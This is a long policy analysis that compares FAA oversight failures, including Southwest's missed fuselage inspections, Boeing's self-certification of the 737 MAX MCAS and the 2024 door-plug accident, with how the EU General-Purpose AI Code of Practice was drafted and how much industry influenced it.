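In December 2025 the Senate passed the ROTOR Act, which centres on position-sharing equipment. Four months later the House approved its own bill, the ALERT Act, which would require a new database to monitor close encounters, according to the website Legis1. The NTSB (2026) had refused to support the ALERT Act as introduced, mainly because it would not have required ADS-B In on all aircraft that must broadcast their position.

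The two chambers took until December to settle their differences, and the military provisions were among the last to be resolved. Walsh (2026), in *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate*, reported on 18 November that negotiators had agreed on the equipment but not on those provisions. They announced a final deal on 7 December, but it still needed a vote, according to ABC News' *Congress ready to vote on aviation safety reforms* (2026).

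Walsh's *Congress Reaches Deal On ROTOR Act, Expanding ADS-B In Requirements* (2026) says the bill would require ADS-B In by 2031. The bill would also narrow the exemption that lets military aircraft on sensitive missions fly without broadcasting their position. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Deal Reached on Bipartisan ROTOR ACT* (2026) says routine and proficiency flights would no longer qualify. The Army had counted the Black Hawk's flight as sensitive, although its purpose was a pilot's annual evaluation.

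The exemption did not cause this collision. The NTSB found that radar was tracking the helicopter anyway, and that the jet had no ADS-B In to receive a broadcast. Ending the exemption would still make the new equipment more useful, because a cockpit display works best when every nearby aircraft is broadcasting. The bill would also require reviews of helicopter routes nationwide, create a joint office of the FAA and the Department of Defense, and have an expert panel evaluate the FAA's new safety management system. The voluntary arrangements had let the Army stay out, but the bill would require the military to take part in some of this work.

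## Southwest Airlines and the Boeing 737 MAX: cooperation that weakened oversight

Before the Washington collision, the FAA overlooked a hazard in airspace it ran itself. Two earlier failures involved companies it had trusted to check their own work. In 2007, Southwest Airlines disclosed that it had missed required inspections, and an FAA supervisor let it keep flying the aircraft. Boeing employees acting for the FAA approved parts of the 737 MAX, whose flight-control software later contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people.

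### The bargain behind voluntary disclosure

An airline that reports its own breach of the rules can avoid a fine under the FAA's Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program. Sabatini (2008), in *Critical Lapses in FAA Safety Oversight of Airlines*, gave Congress the conditions. Nicholas Sabatini was then the FAA's head of safety. The airline has to meet all five:

- It tells the FAA immediately, before the agency finds out in some other way.
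- The breach was inadvertent.
- The breach does not cast doubt on the airline's fitness to operate.
- The airline stops the breach at once.
- It develops a full fix, with a schedule, and later audits itself to see whether the fix worked.

The FAA then closes the case with a letter. Sabatini said that airlines used to warn their staff against cooperating with the agency and corrected their mistakes privately, so nobody else learned from those mistakes. After the programmes began, some airlines reported that they had installed equipment wrongly, which allowed the FAA to clarify the instructions for mechanics everywhere.

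The fourth condition matters most because the FAA waives punishment for past flights to prevent further unsafe ones, and it gains little if the airline reports a breach but continues it.

### The step Southwest skipped

In 1988 an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 lost a large part of its upper fuselage at 24,000 feet, and a flight attendant died. The FAA later ordered airlines to check older 737s for fuselage cracks. Its 2004 directive required an inspection every 4,500 flights once an aircraft had flown 35,000 flights. An airline must ground any aircraft that has missed such an inspection, and an FAA inspector who learns of a missed inspection must make sure the airline grounds the aircraft.

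On 15 March 2007, Southwest told the FAA supervisor overseeing its maintenance that up to 100 aircraft might be overdue. He encouraged it to file a formal disclosure but did not order it to ground them. Southwest filed the disclosure on 19 March, giving the number as 47 and stating that the breach had stopped. In fact, the supervisor had given it verbal permission to keep flying the aircraft, and it did so until 23 March.

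Calvin Scovel, the Transportation Department's Inspector General, investigated at the request of Congress. According to the DOT Office of Inspector General's *Review of FAA’s Safety Oversight of Airlines* (2008), 46 overdue aircraft made 1,451 flights after Southwest first told the FAA, carrying about 145,000 passengers. Before that, the airline had been flying them in breach of the directive for up to nine months. In *Actions Needed To Strengthen FAA’s Safety Oversight and Use of Partnership Programs*, Scovel (2008) put the total at more than 60,000 flights and 6 million passengers. The delay after disclosure was nine days according to his testimony and eight according to his office's later review, probably because only one of them counts 15 March itself.

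Official accounts also differ on how many aircraft had cracks. Sabatini said Southwest found cracks in six, five of which had the type the directive was meant to detect. Those five were about one in nine of the overdue aircraft. Several of the overdue aircraft had passed repeatedly through airports where Southwest could have inspected them sooner.

Besides the fuselage inspections, Southwest had missed checks of the backup rudder system on 70 aircraft, which it disclosed on 20 March. FAA inspector Bobby Boutris testified at a hearing of the House transportation committee in April 2008 that these aircraft flew for another ten days, again with the supervisor's consent (*Critical Lapses in Federal Aviation Administration Safety Oversight of Airlines*, 2008).

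Southwest's promised fix was also weak. It said it had counselled its staff on reviewing directives properly and would add one employee to the group responsible. The supervisor accepted this in April 2007. Southwest then reported five more breaches of inspection directives, two of them involving the same directive. It discovered one of those two, in March 2008, only because the Inspector General had asked it to check its earlier figures. The FAA did not obtain a list of the aircraft in the original disclosure until November 2007, eight months after the disclosure was filed.

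The disclosure may not have been fully voluntary. On 26 February 2007, Boutris had told Southwest that he planned to check its aircraft records for missed directives. He was due to start on 15 March, the day Southwest reported the problem. He concluded that the airline had searched its records because he was about to. If so, Southwest still met the first condition, but the FAA waived a fine in return for information it would probably have had within days.

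### Southwest's defence

Herb Kelleher, the airline's co-founder, and Gary Kelly, its chief executive, apologised at the hearing for not grounding the aircraft. Kelleher said Southwest had replaced many fuselage panels, so most inspections were no longer needed, but an engineering document had overlooked one small area that still needed them. Southwest kept flying because the FAA supervisor said it could. Kelly added that mechanics had inspected the aircraft many times for other purposes, and that the 737's design would keep a small crack from causing a disaster. Boeing agreed there had been no safety problem.

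They may have been right that a repeat of the Aloha accident was very unlikely. But the FAA had issued the directive because it judged the risk unacceptable, and neither Southwest nor one supervisor had the authority to overrule the directive. Boutris pointed out that Boeing was giving an opinion on behalf of its largest customer.

### Why one supervisor could agree to it

The supervisor later admitted he had been wrong. He told FAA investigators that "politically, I felt that grounding the SWA aircraft would have negative consequences" for the agency. This suggests he was protecting the FAA from embarrassment as well as sparing Southwest.

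He could do so because the programme let one official accept a disclosure and close it without a manager's review. His contact at Southwest was also a former subordinate, an FAA inspector who left the agency in 2006 and joined the airline two weeks later. The former inspector managed both Southwest's compliance with directives and its voluntary disclosures.

Routine inspections were also unlikely to catch the problem. FAA inspectors were supposed to examine Southwest's system for complying with directives every five years, but had last done so in 1999. The Inspector General counted 21 key inspections that were at least five years overdue when Southwest made its disclosure.

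The Inspector General also criticised the FAA's "customer service initiative", launched in 2003, which defined the agency's customers as the people and companies that asked it for certificates and other services. Boutris testified that airlines constantly reminded inspectors of this, and that Southwest managers had threatened to have him removed with a phone call. The initiative probably made it harder for an inspector to refuse an airline's request, although it did not authorise anyone to waive a safety directive.

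### What happened to the inspectors who objected

Boutris had raised concerns about Southwest's handling of directives since 2003. While inspecting at Chicago Midway on 22 March 2007, he saw mechanics repairing a crack in one of the overdue aircraft. He reported it to his office manager, Michael Mills, who asked the FAA's regional office to investigate.

The FAA then received an anonymous complaint about Boutris. Mills said the supervisor had told him it came from a Southwest representative. Nobody substantiated the complaint, but the FAA removed Boutris from his oversight duties for five months. It removed Mills as office manager in May, soon after he reported the overdue inspections. A second inspector, Douglas Peters, testified that the new manager pointed to a photograph of his family and said he would hate to see Peters jeopardise his and his wife's careers. The FAA transferred the supervisor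 to another office.

An internal FAA review found in April 2007 that the supervisor had condoned the flights, but the agency did not begin enforcement against Southwest until November. By then, Boutris and Peters had taken their evidence to Congress and to the federal office that protects whistleblowers. The FAA proposed a fine of $10.2 million in March 2008, a month before the hearing. Southwest settled for $7.5 million the following year.

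John Bassler, another FAA inspector in the office, testified that the whistleblowers' dislike of the supervisor seemed personal and that he felt they were targeting him too. FAA managers had also treated the dispute as a clash of personalities, and in 2006 a review team recommended team-building exercises. The hostility was real, but it drew attention away from whether the supervisor was letting Southwest break the rules, which the managers could have settled by checking the records. A review in December 2005 had already found five cases in which the supervisor sent the airline a letter when he should have started enforcement action.

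### What the FAA changed

The Inspector General made eight recommendations, and the FAA agreed to carry out six of them. From May 2008 an FAA office manager had to approve each disclosure and confirm that the airline had completed its fix before closing the case. The FAA also began work on a rule to bar its former inspectors, for two years after leaving the agency, from representing an airline they had inspected. It finished the rule in 2011.

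The FAA refused to rotate supervising inspectors between airlines, citing the cost and the burden on inspectors' families. It estimated that rotating only the principal inspectors would cost $12 million a year, not much more than the fine it had just proposed for Southwest. The Inspector General suggested cheaper alternatives, such as checking for overly close relationships and reassigning the inspectors involved.

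The FAA also declined to set up an independent office to investigate its employees' safety concerns. It instead offered a new internal reporting system, which the Inspector General called unacceptable because it added another step to a process that had already failed. Congress created an independent office in 2012. A team of outside experts also spent 120 days reviewing the FAA and made 13 recommendations, including on voluntary disclosure and the agency's culture, according to AeroSafety World.

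None of these reviewers wanted to end voluntary disclosure. Scovel said that it could reveal problems the FAA would otherwise miss, provided it did not become "an easy amnesty path". Boutris gave an example of such amnesty from the separate programme for employees' reports. A Southwest mechanic fitted the wrong type of wheel and tyre to a 737, and the airline improved the paperwork. After a second mechanic made the same mistake, the airline marked the tyres in large letters. When it happened a third time, the programme accepted that report too, although it is hard to see what anyone learned from it.

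The changes did not solve the problem at Southwest. FAA's *Major Management and Performance Challenges* lists a later Inspector General audit, from 2020, titled *FAA Has Not Effectively Overseen Southwest Airlines' Systems for Managing Safety Risks*. The FAA is still short of inspectors to check what airlines tell it. *Oversight of Department of Transportation Programs and Activities* (Behm, 2026) reports that a third of the inspector posts in the FAA's office for United Airlines were vacant, and that inspectors had trouble obtaining records from airlines' safety management systems.

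### How Boeing employees came to act for the FAA

The FAA has to approve an aircraft's design before airlines can fly it, and approval involves thousands of calculations, tests and documents. The FAA has long delegated some of this work to qualified people in industry. It used to appoint individual engineers, who dealt with the agency directly, but since 2009 it has delegated to Boeing as an organisation. A unit inside the company checks that designs meet the rules and can approve many of them on the FAA's behalf. Boeing pays the salaries of the unit's members, who numbered about 1,500 at the time of the MAX.

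When an airline voluntarily discloses a breach, the FAA learns of it and decides what to do. Under delegation, a Boeing employee can make the decision instead, so the FAA may never learn that one was needed.

### How the 737 MAX software passed its safety assessment

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted farther forward, which tended to push the nose up in some steep manoeuvres. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

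In the original design, MCAS worked only in rare high-speed manoeuvres. It needed readings of both the wing's angle to the oncoming air and the forces on the aircraft to activate, and it could move the stabiliser by up to 0.6 degrees. After flight tests in 2016, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and allowed it to move the stabiliser by 2.5 degrees at a time and to activate repeatedly. Boeing also removed the requirement for a force reading, so one faulty angle sensor was enough to set it off.

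In its safety assessment, Boeing rated a false activation in normal flight as "major", two levels below "catastrophic". The rating mattered because the rules do not allow a single failure to cause a catastrophic event, and a higher rating would have ruled out relying on one sensor. Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and respond within about four seconds, and the rating depended on this.

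Boeing had evidence against this assumption. The House transportation committee reported in September 2020 that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012 and had judged the result catastrophic. Some of the Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew of the test, but the committee found no evidence that they told the agency. In 2013 one of these employees also agreed to a plan to describe MCAS outside the company as part of an existing system. Boeing staff had worried that calling it new would mean more certification work and pilot training.

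The FAA's flight-test staff knew that the 2016 change had made MCAS more powerful, according to the Inspector General, but key certification engineers and the officials who set pilot training said they did not. Boeing's chief technical pilot asked the training officials to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and they agreed. In a 2021 settlement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived these officials. A jury acquitted the chief technical pilot of fraud in 2022.

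Boeing had a financial reason to avoid extra pilot training. The House committee found that the company had promised Southwest a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training for MAX pilots.

On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor reading activated MCAS on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia. The aircraft crashed, killing all 189 people aboard. The FAA then estimated that without a fix, the MAX fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. It let the MAX keep flying while Boeing changed the software, and told airlines to remind pilots how to respond. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in similar circumstances, killing 157 people. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later and did not clear it to fly again until November 2020, after Boeing had redesigned MCAS to compare two sensors.

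The FAA's decision after the first crash is the hardest to blame on delegation, because by then the agency knew about MCAS and had made its own estimate of the risk.

### What the two reviews concluded

A team from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities reviewed the certification in 2019. This Joint Authorities Technical Review found that nobody had assessed MCAS as a complete system. Boeing had divided the information among several documents, and the FAA did not know enough about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's checks were adequate. The review also found signs that Boeing had put undue pressure on some members of its delegated unit. About 45 FAA employees oversaw the unit, roughly one for every 33 members.

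The House committee went further, blaming the crashes on Boeing's faulty assumptions and secrecy and "grossly insufficient oversight" by the FAA. It cited a 2016 company survey in which 39 percent of the unit's members who responded reported undue pressure. The committee also found that FAA managers had overruled their own technical experts in Boeing's favour on other safety questions, including the protection of the MAX's rudder cables. Those decisions are the best evidence that Boeing influenced the FAA itself, since delegation alone does not explain why managers sided with the company against the agency's own engineers.

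### The case for delegation

The FAA could not easily do all this work itself. Its acting head told the Senate in March 2019 that ending delegation would take about 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion. Manufacturers also employ many of the people who understand a new design best. An advisory committee appointed by the Transportation Secretary concluded in January 2020 that the system was effective. Defenders of the system can also point to decades in which the FAA delegated work on aircraft that proved very safe.

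That record supports delegation in general more than the version used for the MAX, because the FAA approved many of those aircraft when it still appointed the engineers individually. A good average record is also weak evidence of how delegation works in the rare case when an honest answer would cost the company a great deal of money. The argument about staffing is stronger, but the FAA could still delegate only routine work and itself review any system that can take control from the pilots.

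Congress took roughly this approach in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. The law kept delegation but gave the FAA a say over who serves in a company's unit, and it prohibited managers from interfering with unit members' work. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about safety-critical systems such as MCAS. Before the FAA can delegate approval of a critical new feature, it must also check the feature's underlying assumptions about pilots' behaviour.

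The law also required an independent panel to review Boeing's safety culture. The panel reported in February 2024 that Boeing's reorganisation of its unit had reduced the opportunities for retaliation but had not eliminated them.

### The door-plug accident and Boeing's authority in 2026

On 5 January 2024 a panel covering an unused exit blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight, but nobody died. Boeing workers had removed the panel in the factory and put it back without the four bolts that held it in place, and Boeing had no record of the work. The NTSB blamed Boeing's inadequate training, guidance and supervision of its factory workers. It also faulted the FAA, whose inspections and audits had failed to make Boeing correct a recurring problem with records of such work.

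Taking back some of Boeing's authority was not enough to prevent the accident. In 2019, the FAA stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates for the MAX. These certificates are the final confirmation that an individual aircraft is safe to fly. The FAA was issuing them itself when the Alaska aircraft left the factory, and its final check did not catch the missing bolts. Boeing kept its broader delegated authority, including over designs, throughout this period.

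After the accident, the FAA limited MAX production to 38 aircraft a month. It later sought a $3.1 million fine for alleged violations between September 2023 and February 2024, according to Value the Markets' *FAA restores Boeing's ability to certify Max jets for flight*. *Boeing's $3.1 Million FAA Fine Payment Went Undisclosed* (Ryan, 2026) reports that Boeing has paid the fine.

Boeing has since regained most of what it lost. The FAA renewed its delegated authority for three years in May 2025. In September 2025 Boeing began issuing airworthiness certificates for some MAX and 787 aircraft, alternating weeks with the FAA. The FAA (2026) announced that it had found similar production quality whichever of them issued the certificates, and that Boeing could issue them for all aircraft of both types from 20 July 2026. Funk (2026) reports in *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets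 as airworthy* that the monthly production limit had risen to 47 by that summer.

The comparison of alternate weeks is reasonable evidence that Boeing can do the final check as well as the FAA. But Boeing knew that the FAA was comparing the results, and the trial did not test whether Boeing employees would report a serious design problem if doing so threatened a deadline. The FAA's better argument is that its inspectors can now spend more time earlier in production, where they would have had a better chance of finding the missing bolts.

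The FAA has kept closer control of new designs. The FAA (2026) says it performed or directly reviewed much of the work on flight controls, safety assessments and pilots' behaviour before approving the MAX 7 on 3 August 2026. It also required changes to the flight-control software and crew alerts. It approved the MAX 10 in October, which triggered new safety requirements for the whole MAX fleet (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*).

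FAA head Bryan Bedford said in July that the aim was "to be more collaborative in the decision-making process" without softening the rules (Shepardson, *FAA restores Boeing authority to certify 737 MAX, 787 planes*, 2026). The Inspector General had used the phrase "overly collaborative" to describe what went wrong at Southwest. The Inspector General's office has now opened an audit of how the FAA oversees manufacturers and their suppliers (Focal News, *FAA's Oversight of Boeing Under New Scrutiny as Inspector General Opens Audit*, 2026).

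### One company's compliance and hazards common to all

CAST studies hazards that all its members face, whereas Southwest and Boeing were each dealing with the FAA about their own compliance. Honest answers could have led to grounded aircraft or an expensive redesign, and no competitor or union was there to question what either company said. The FAA also got many of the crucial facts from Southwest and Boeing rather than from independent accident investigators.

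These cases are therefore weak evidence against CAST, and better evidence against letting a single official accept a company's assurances or letting a company's employees approve its riskiest systems without an independent check. AI companies that assess their own models under the EU's Code are more like Boeing than like an airline studying other companies' crashes.

But working on common hazards did not protect Boeing from its own mistakes. Boeing employee Michael Snow had co-chaired the CAST team that identified ineffective alerts and confusion about automation as recurring problems. CAST published the resulting plan in 2014, while Boeing was developing the MAX. Two years later, Boeing made MCAS more powerful and asked the FAA to leave it out of the pilots' manual.

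## How the EU Code of Practice was drafted

The AI Office appointed thirteen outside experts to write the Code. AI companies could advise the experts, object to their drafts and refuse to sign the result. They had no authority comparable to that of Boeing, which paid the employees who approved parts of the 737 MAX on the FAA's behalf.

EU product laws usually leave this kind of detail to technical standards. European standards bodies write these mainly through industry experts, according to Laura Caroli's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS. The AI Act's provisions on general-purpose AI were vague because negotiators added them late, according to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026). The Act also left too little time to write standards. Its duties for general-purpose AI were to apply a year after it came into force, but a good standard normally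 takes up to four years, Luca Bertuzzi of the news service MLex told Jahangir (2025) in *How the EU's Voluntary AI Code is Testing Industry and Regulators Alike*. The standards process would probably have given industry experts more of the writing than the Code did.

Caroli reports that the AI Office first leaned towards working behind closed doors and opened the process after public and political pressure.

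### The call for participants

On 30 July 2024 the European AI Office opened a public consultation and invited applications to take part in the drafting. Its *Call for Expression of Interest* (2024) set the rules for taking part and gave applicants until 25 August. Providers had to show that they operated in the EU or had taken real steps towards doing so. Civil society and rightsholders' groups needed a presence in the EU and had to be representative of the people affected, so the AI Office advised individual rightsholders to work through an association. Academics and other experts could apply from anywhere, as individuals. Participation was unpaid, which matters less to a company with a policy department than to a charity with only one person working on the Code.

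The consultation closed on 18 September with 427 submissions, on which the Chairs were to base their first draft. By Caroli's figures, nearly 1,000 people attended the opening plenary on 30 September, of whom more than two-thirds were academics and individual experts, 21 percent were from industry, and 4 percent, or about 40 people, were from model providers.

Google complained to the Commission in January 2025 that other stakeholders "heavily outweighed" model developers. Other stakeholders did outnumber developers, but participants never voted on the text, so their numbers are a poor measure of their influence.

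### Who held the pen

The plenary split into four working groups, and participants could join as many as they liked. The Chairs' task was to synthesise the submissions and comments into a text. The European Commission's *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) names the people who led each group:

- transparency and copyright: Nuria Oliver, an AI researcher who directs a foundation in Alicante, and Alexander Peukert, a copyright professor in Frankfurt
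- risk assessment: Matthias Samwald, an AI researcher at the Medical University of Vienna
- technical risk mitigation: Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, a winner of the Turing Award
- companies' internal governance: Marietje Schaake, a Stanford fellow and former member of the European Parliament

Eight vice-chairs worked with the chairs. They included Alexander Zacherl, who had worked at DeepMind and helped build the research team at the UK's AI Safety Institute, and Nitarshan Rajkumar, who co-founded that institute. The Commission's biographies do not list a current job at a provider for any of the thirteen chairs and vice-chairs.

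Besides expertise and independence, the AI Office looked for the ability to do the job and a balance of countries and genders. Candidates could have no financial or other interest that might affect their impartiality, and had to declare any direct or indirect interests. In its call, the AI Office said only that it "might" publish the declarations, so the check depended on the candidates' honesty and the AI Office's judgement. A comment article in Euronews (2024) had warned that the choice would be hard, because the field was young and many of its leading experts lived outside the EU.

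The case for independent Chairs is that a provider could write the rules to suit its own models, and a publisher or campaign group could write them to advance its own cause. When outsiders draft the rules, every participant has to persuade someone who will not be affected by them. The drawback was that thirteen unpaid volunteers had to produce a detailed regulatory text alongside their normal work.

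The AI Office gave them legal advice and organisational support. The call required the risk assessment group to start from the AI Office's proposed list of systemic risks.

The AI Office also hired a consortium of two consultancies, Wavestone and Intellera, and a Brussels think tank, CEPS. The call had described the contractors' work as logistical and administrative, including "consolidating inputs". *Coded for Privileged Access*, a critical investigation by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl, quotes insiders who said the consortium dealt with participants, collected questions for meetings, and reviewed or summarised written comments for the drafting. The investigation does not accuse the consortium of writing any of the Code. But summarising gives a contractor some influence when the Chairs have hundreds of submissions to get through, because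 they may never see a point that the summary omits.

All three contractors had links to providers. Wavestone was helping French companies adopt Microsoft's Copilot, and Microsoft gave it a partner award in late 2024. Intellera belongs to Accenture, which sells generative AI services. CEPS's paying members included Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Apple. Kroet (2025) reports in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* that the two campaign groups took the matter to the European Ombudsman, the EU's watchdog for maladministration.

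Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the investigators that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest. He asked whether the contractors had declared them and whether the Commission had checked. The Commission had asked bidders about conflicts, but Wavestone would not say what work it did. The public therefore knows less about the AI Office's vetting of these paid contractors than about its vetting of the Chairs, who were unpaid.

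### Three drafts in four months

| Stage | Opened or published | Comments due | Written submissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultation, before any draft | 30 July 2024 | 18 September 2024 | 427 |
| First draft | 14 November 2024 | 28 November 2024 | 354 |
| Second draft | 19 December 2024 | 15 January 2025 | 336 |
| Third draft | 11 March 2025 | 30 March 2025 | Probably 480 or more |
| Final text | 10 July 2025 | – | – |

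The first three counts come from the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The last is inferred from the Commission's later total of more than 1,600, since the three known counts add up to 1,117. The Commission also counted 40 workshops, which probably include working group meetings, since its timeline lists the provider workshops of late March 2025 as only the fourth round.

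The Chairs had three weeks between the deadline for comments on the first draft and the publication of the second. To read all 354 submissions in that time, they would have had to get through about 17 a day while rewriting the text.

The Chairs wrote in the European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) that they had had "insufficient time" for detailed proposals. In their opening statement in the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), they warned that a suggestion they had adopted might still be removed later. A passage might also be unchanged because they had not got to it yet, so someone who had commented on it could not tell whether the Chairs had rejected the comment or not yet considered it.

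The third draft came about three weeks late. After its comment period closed, the Chairs spent more than three months on the final text, their longest period of revision. They published no further drafts in that time, so most participants could not see what they were changing.

### What an ordinary participant could do

Each working group met online after each draft. The European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024) says participants could give spoken feedback, ask the Chairs questions and answer the Chairs' questions in polls.

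Participants told Corporate Europe Observatory that the process was more restricted. They submitted questions beforehand through an online tool, others voted for the ones they liked, and the AI Office normally took the top ten. Participants could not unmute themselves. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, a rights organisation, said there was no chat either, only emojis for reacting to speakers. Anyone who wanted to speak had to apply for a slot, sometimes before seeing the document under discussion. The two accounts are compatible if only people with a slot could talk.

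Voting on questions favoured whichever group had the most people online, which was not the providers. But it also made it hard to pursue technical points that interested only a few people, and participants who got an unsatisfactory answer had little chance to follow up.

Participants also had trouble finding allies. Nicole Pfister Fetz of the European Writers' Council asked for a full list of individual participants and did not get one, so she wrote down the names she saw on screen and looked them up afterwards. CAST's members, by contrast, know who the other members are and on whose behalf each can make commitments.

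Written comments were therefore the main way to influence the text. Participants had 14 days to comment on the first draft, 27 on the second (over Christmas) and 19 on the third. Partnership on AI, a non-profit that large technology companies helped to found, says in *Shaping the EU AI Act's Code of Practice* that it contributed to all four working groups, commented on several drafts and saw most of its recommendations in the final Code. The European Writers' Council, in *EWC raises concerns of the Code of Practice procedures* (2025), calls the procedures flawed and favourable to the AI industry. Each organisation's verdict probably depends partly on whether it got what it wanted. Partnership on AI's recommendations might also have appeared in the Code without its comments, because the Chairs may have already agreed with them or heard the same points from others.

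### The providers' own workshops

Providers could do everything other participants could, and they also met the Chairs separately in each drafting round. The first workshop was on 23 October 2024, three weeks before the first draft. According to the European Commission's *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers* (2024), the Chairs led the discussion with guiding questions, some drawn from the companies' consultation submissions. The meeting followed Chatham House rules, under which people may repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it.

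Corporate Europe Observatory reports that 15 US companies were on the invitation list, nearly half the total. They included Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic. The European companies included Mistral AI.

The AI Office promised to give all participants high-level minutes of these meetings. In December 2024 the Commission still said it would share them, but the following spring the campaign groups' sources said they had not received any. This was a serious gap because if a company told the Chairs that a safety test was unworkable, an academic who knew better would not know to reply.

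The official reason for the workshops was that the Code was mainly addressed to providers. Caroli adds a practical reason, which is that the workshops let the AI Office check whether the proposed measures were feasible. She also expected the frankest exchanges to happen there, which would make the other groups less relevant.

The feasibility argument is a good one. A provider knows how long an evaluation takes and what would delay a release, and rules written without that knowledge may be impossible to follow. But a company may also call something impossible when it is only expensive. Some of the Chairs could probably tell the difference, especially Zacherl, who had helped set up an AI evaluation team at the UK institute. On other subjects, the Chairs had less to check the companies' claims against.

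Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain thought the arrangement could be seen as a compromise. The AI Office let civil society take part, which the Act did not require, and gave providers direct access to the Chairs.

Other groups got separate sessions much later than providers, who had their first private session before there was a draft to discuss. The third and last public draft came out in March 2025. The Chairs planned to follow it with extra workshops for civil society and for downstream companies, which build products on other companies' models, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025). Van der Geest said civil society had only one such workshop, where the organisers said only minor changes were still possible. The difference in timing probably mattered more than the number of meetings.

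### The final text and its assessment

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the final Code includes a statement by the Chairs responsible for it. They acknowledged "difficult trade-offs" and legal constraints, but called the result the best framework of its kind in the world. They had written it for only 5 to 15 providers. They warned that the AI Act's computing threshold might cover hundreds of models within a few years, and urged the Commission to change the threshold or find other ways to limit the rules to the most advanced models.

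The statement also criticised the Commission. It called for the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people (Soares counted 38 in 2026), and said that nobody there was assigned to follow developments at the frontier of AI. The experts were publicly criticising the body that had appointed them, so they were probably independent of it, but this is weaker evidence that they were independent of the providers.

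CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* records that the Commission published its favourable opinion of the Code on 1 August 2025. The AI Board made a separate assessment for the member states. The providers' duties began to apply the next day, on 2 August. Rejecting the Code at that point would have left companies without an agreed way to comply, so both bodies had a strong reason to accept it. The Commission was also judging a text written by people its own AI Office had appointed and advised.

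A member of the European Parliament later complained that the Code sometimes exempts providers from keeping information on energy use that the Act requires. The Commission replied that it could only decide whether the Code as a whole was adequate, and could not amend it. The European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation* announced an inquiry into this answer and asked for a meeting by 20 March 2026. If the Commission is right, once the Chairs had delivered the text, nobody could correct a bad clause before it was approved, so influence over the last revisions mattered a great deal.

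### Whether industry "co-drafted" the Code

The Chairs wrote the Code. The Ombudsman's announcement describes it as guidelines "drawn up by stakeholders", including industry, which is wrong if taken literally. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) more accurately credits the independent experts, with input from stakeholders. But a Chair could adopt a sentence that a company had proposed, so the Chairs' authorship does not establish where the ideas or the wording came from.

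Like the other participants, industry commented on the text, and providers also had additional workshops. It is less clear whether they negotiated it. Under the formal rules, no participant had a vote or a veto. Participants were asked to look for common ground, and the final Code was supposed to reflect their submissions as far as possible while putting the law into practice convincingly. Unlike CAST, the Chairs could adopt a measure without consensus.

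A Code without signatures from the main providers would have embarrassed the Commission, so a provider could press for changes by threatening not to sign, a threat that campaigners and academics could not make. The original plan set aside time at the closing plenary for providers to say whether they expected to use the Code.

There is evidence that the Commission bargained with companies near the end of the drafting. In *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) write that the Commission met separately with a few leading US companies and gave them exclusive access to the latest text. Paul Nemitz had recently retired as a senior Commission official, and Amin Oueslati works for a non-profit that studies AI governance. Both wanted a stricter Code. Bertuzzi, who has less of a stake in the outcome, told Jahangir that the Commission first proposed the year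 of lenient enforcement for signatories in private meetings with providers. This is the clearest case of negotiation, though it concerned enforcement of the law rather than the content of the Code.

The largest providers had more influence than "consulted" suggests, though "co-drafted" overstates their role. The Chairs wrote the Code and more than a thousand people could comment on it, but only providers could give or withhold the signatures the Commission most wanted.

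### Opinions instead of accident reports

The Chairs had much less evidence than an accident-analysis team. Members of CAST's terrain team could disagree about remedies, but they all started from the facts in the same ten investigators' reports. In their opening statements, the Chairs list their sources as the participants' feedback, research on AI governance, international approaches, industry practice, and the experience of providers and working group members. They mention incident databases only as something providers might be expected to monitor in future.

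Some of the most basic questions were still open when the drafting began. In the first draft, the Chairs asked participants how to define severity levels for systemic risks, including the level that would be intolerable without safeguards. Caroli points out that aviation already has measurable and widely accepted definitions of these levels. CAST's analysts could ask whether a warning system would have prevented a particular crash, but the Chairs had no past case to test when judging whether a measure would prevent, for example, a biological attack planned with the help of AI. A confident and well-prepared argument counts for more in those conditions, and large companies have the resources to prepare many of them.

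The Chairs had little choice, because no independent agency had investigated a series of AI disasters for them to study, and waiting for such investigations would have defeated the purpose of the rules. The final safety chapter addresses part of this problem by requiring signatories to keep track, in advance, of the information leading up to a serious incident. According to the chapter, this information is often scattered, and a company may have lost or overwritten it by the time it notices the incident.

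The Chairs also had less time than the terrain team, which took about a year to report on a single type of accident. They had a little over nine months, instead of the seven originally planned, to cover copyright, documentation and every systemic risk.

Providers may have had useful evidence, such as tests in which a model behaved dangerously or safeguards that failed. But they had little incentive to bring it to a drafting workshop, because describing a near-disaster to the Chairs would have given the Chairs a reason to write a stricter rule. Airlines that send worrying records to ASIAS, by contrast, have a promise that the FAA will not use those records for punishment.

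## What changed between the drafts, and the charge that industry shaped the text

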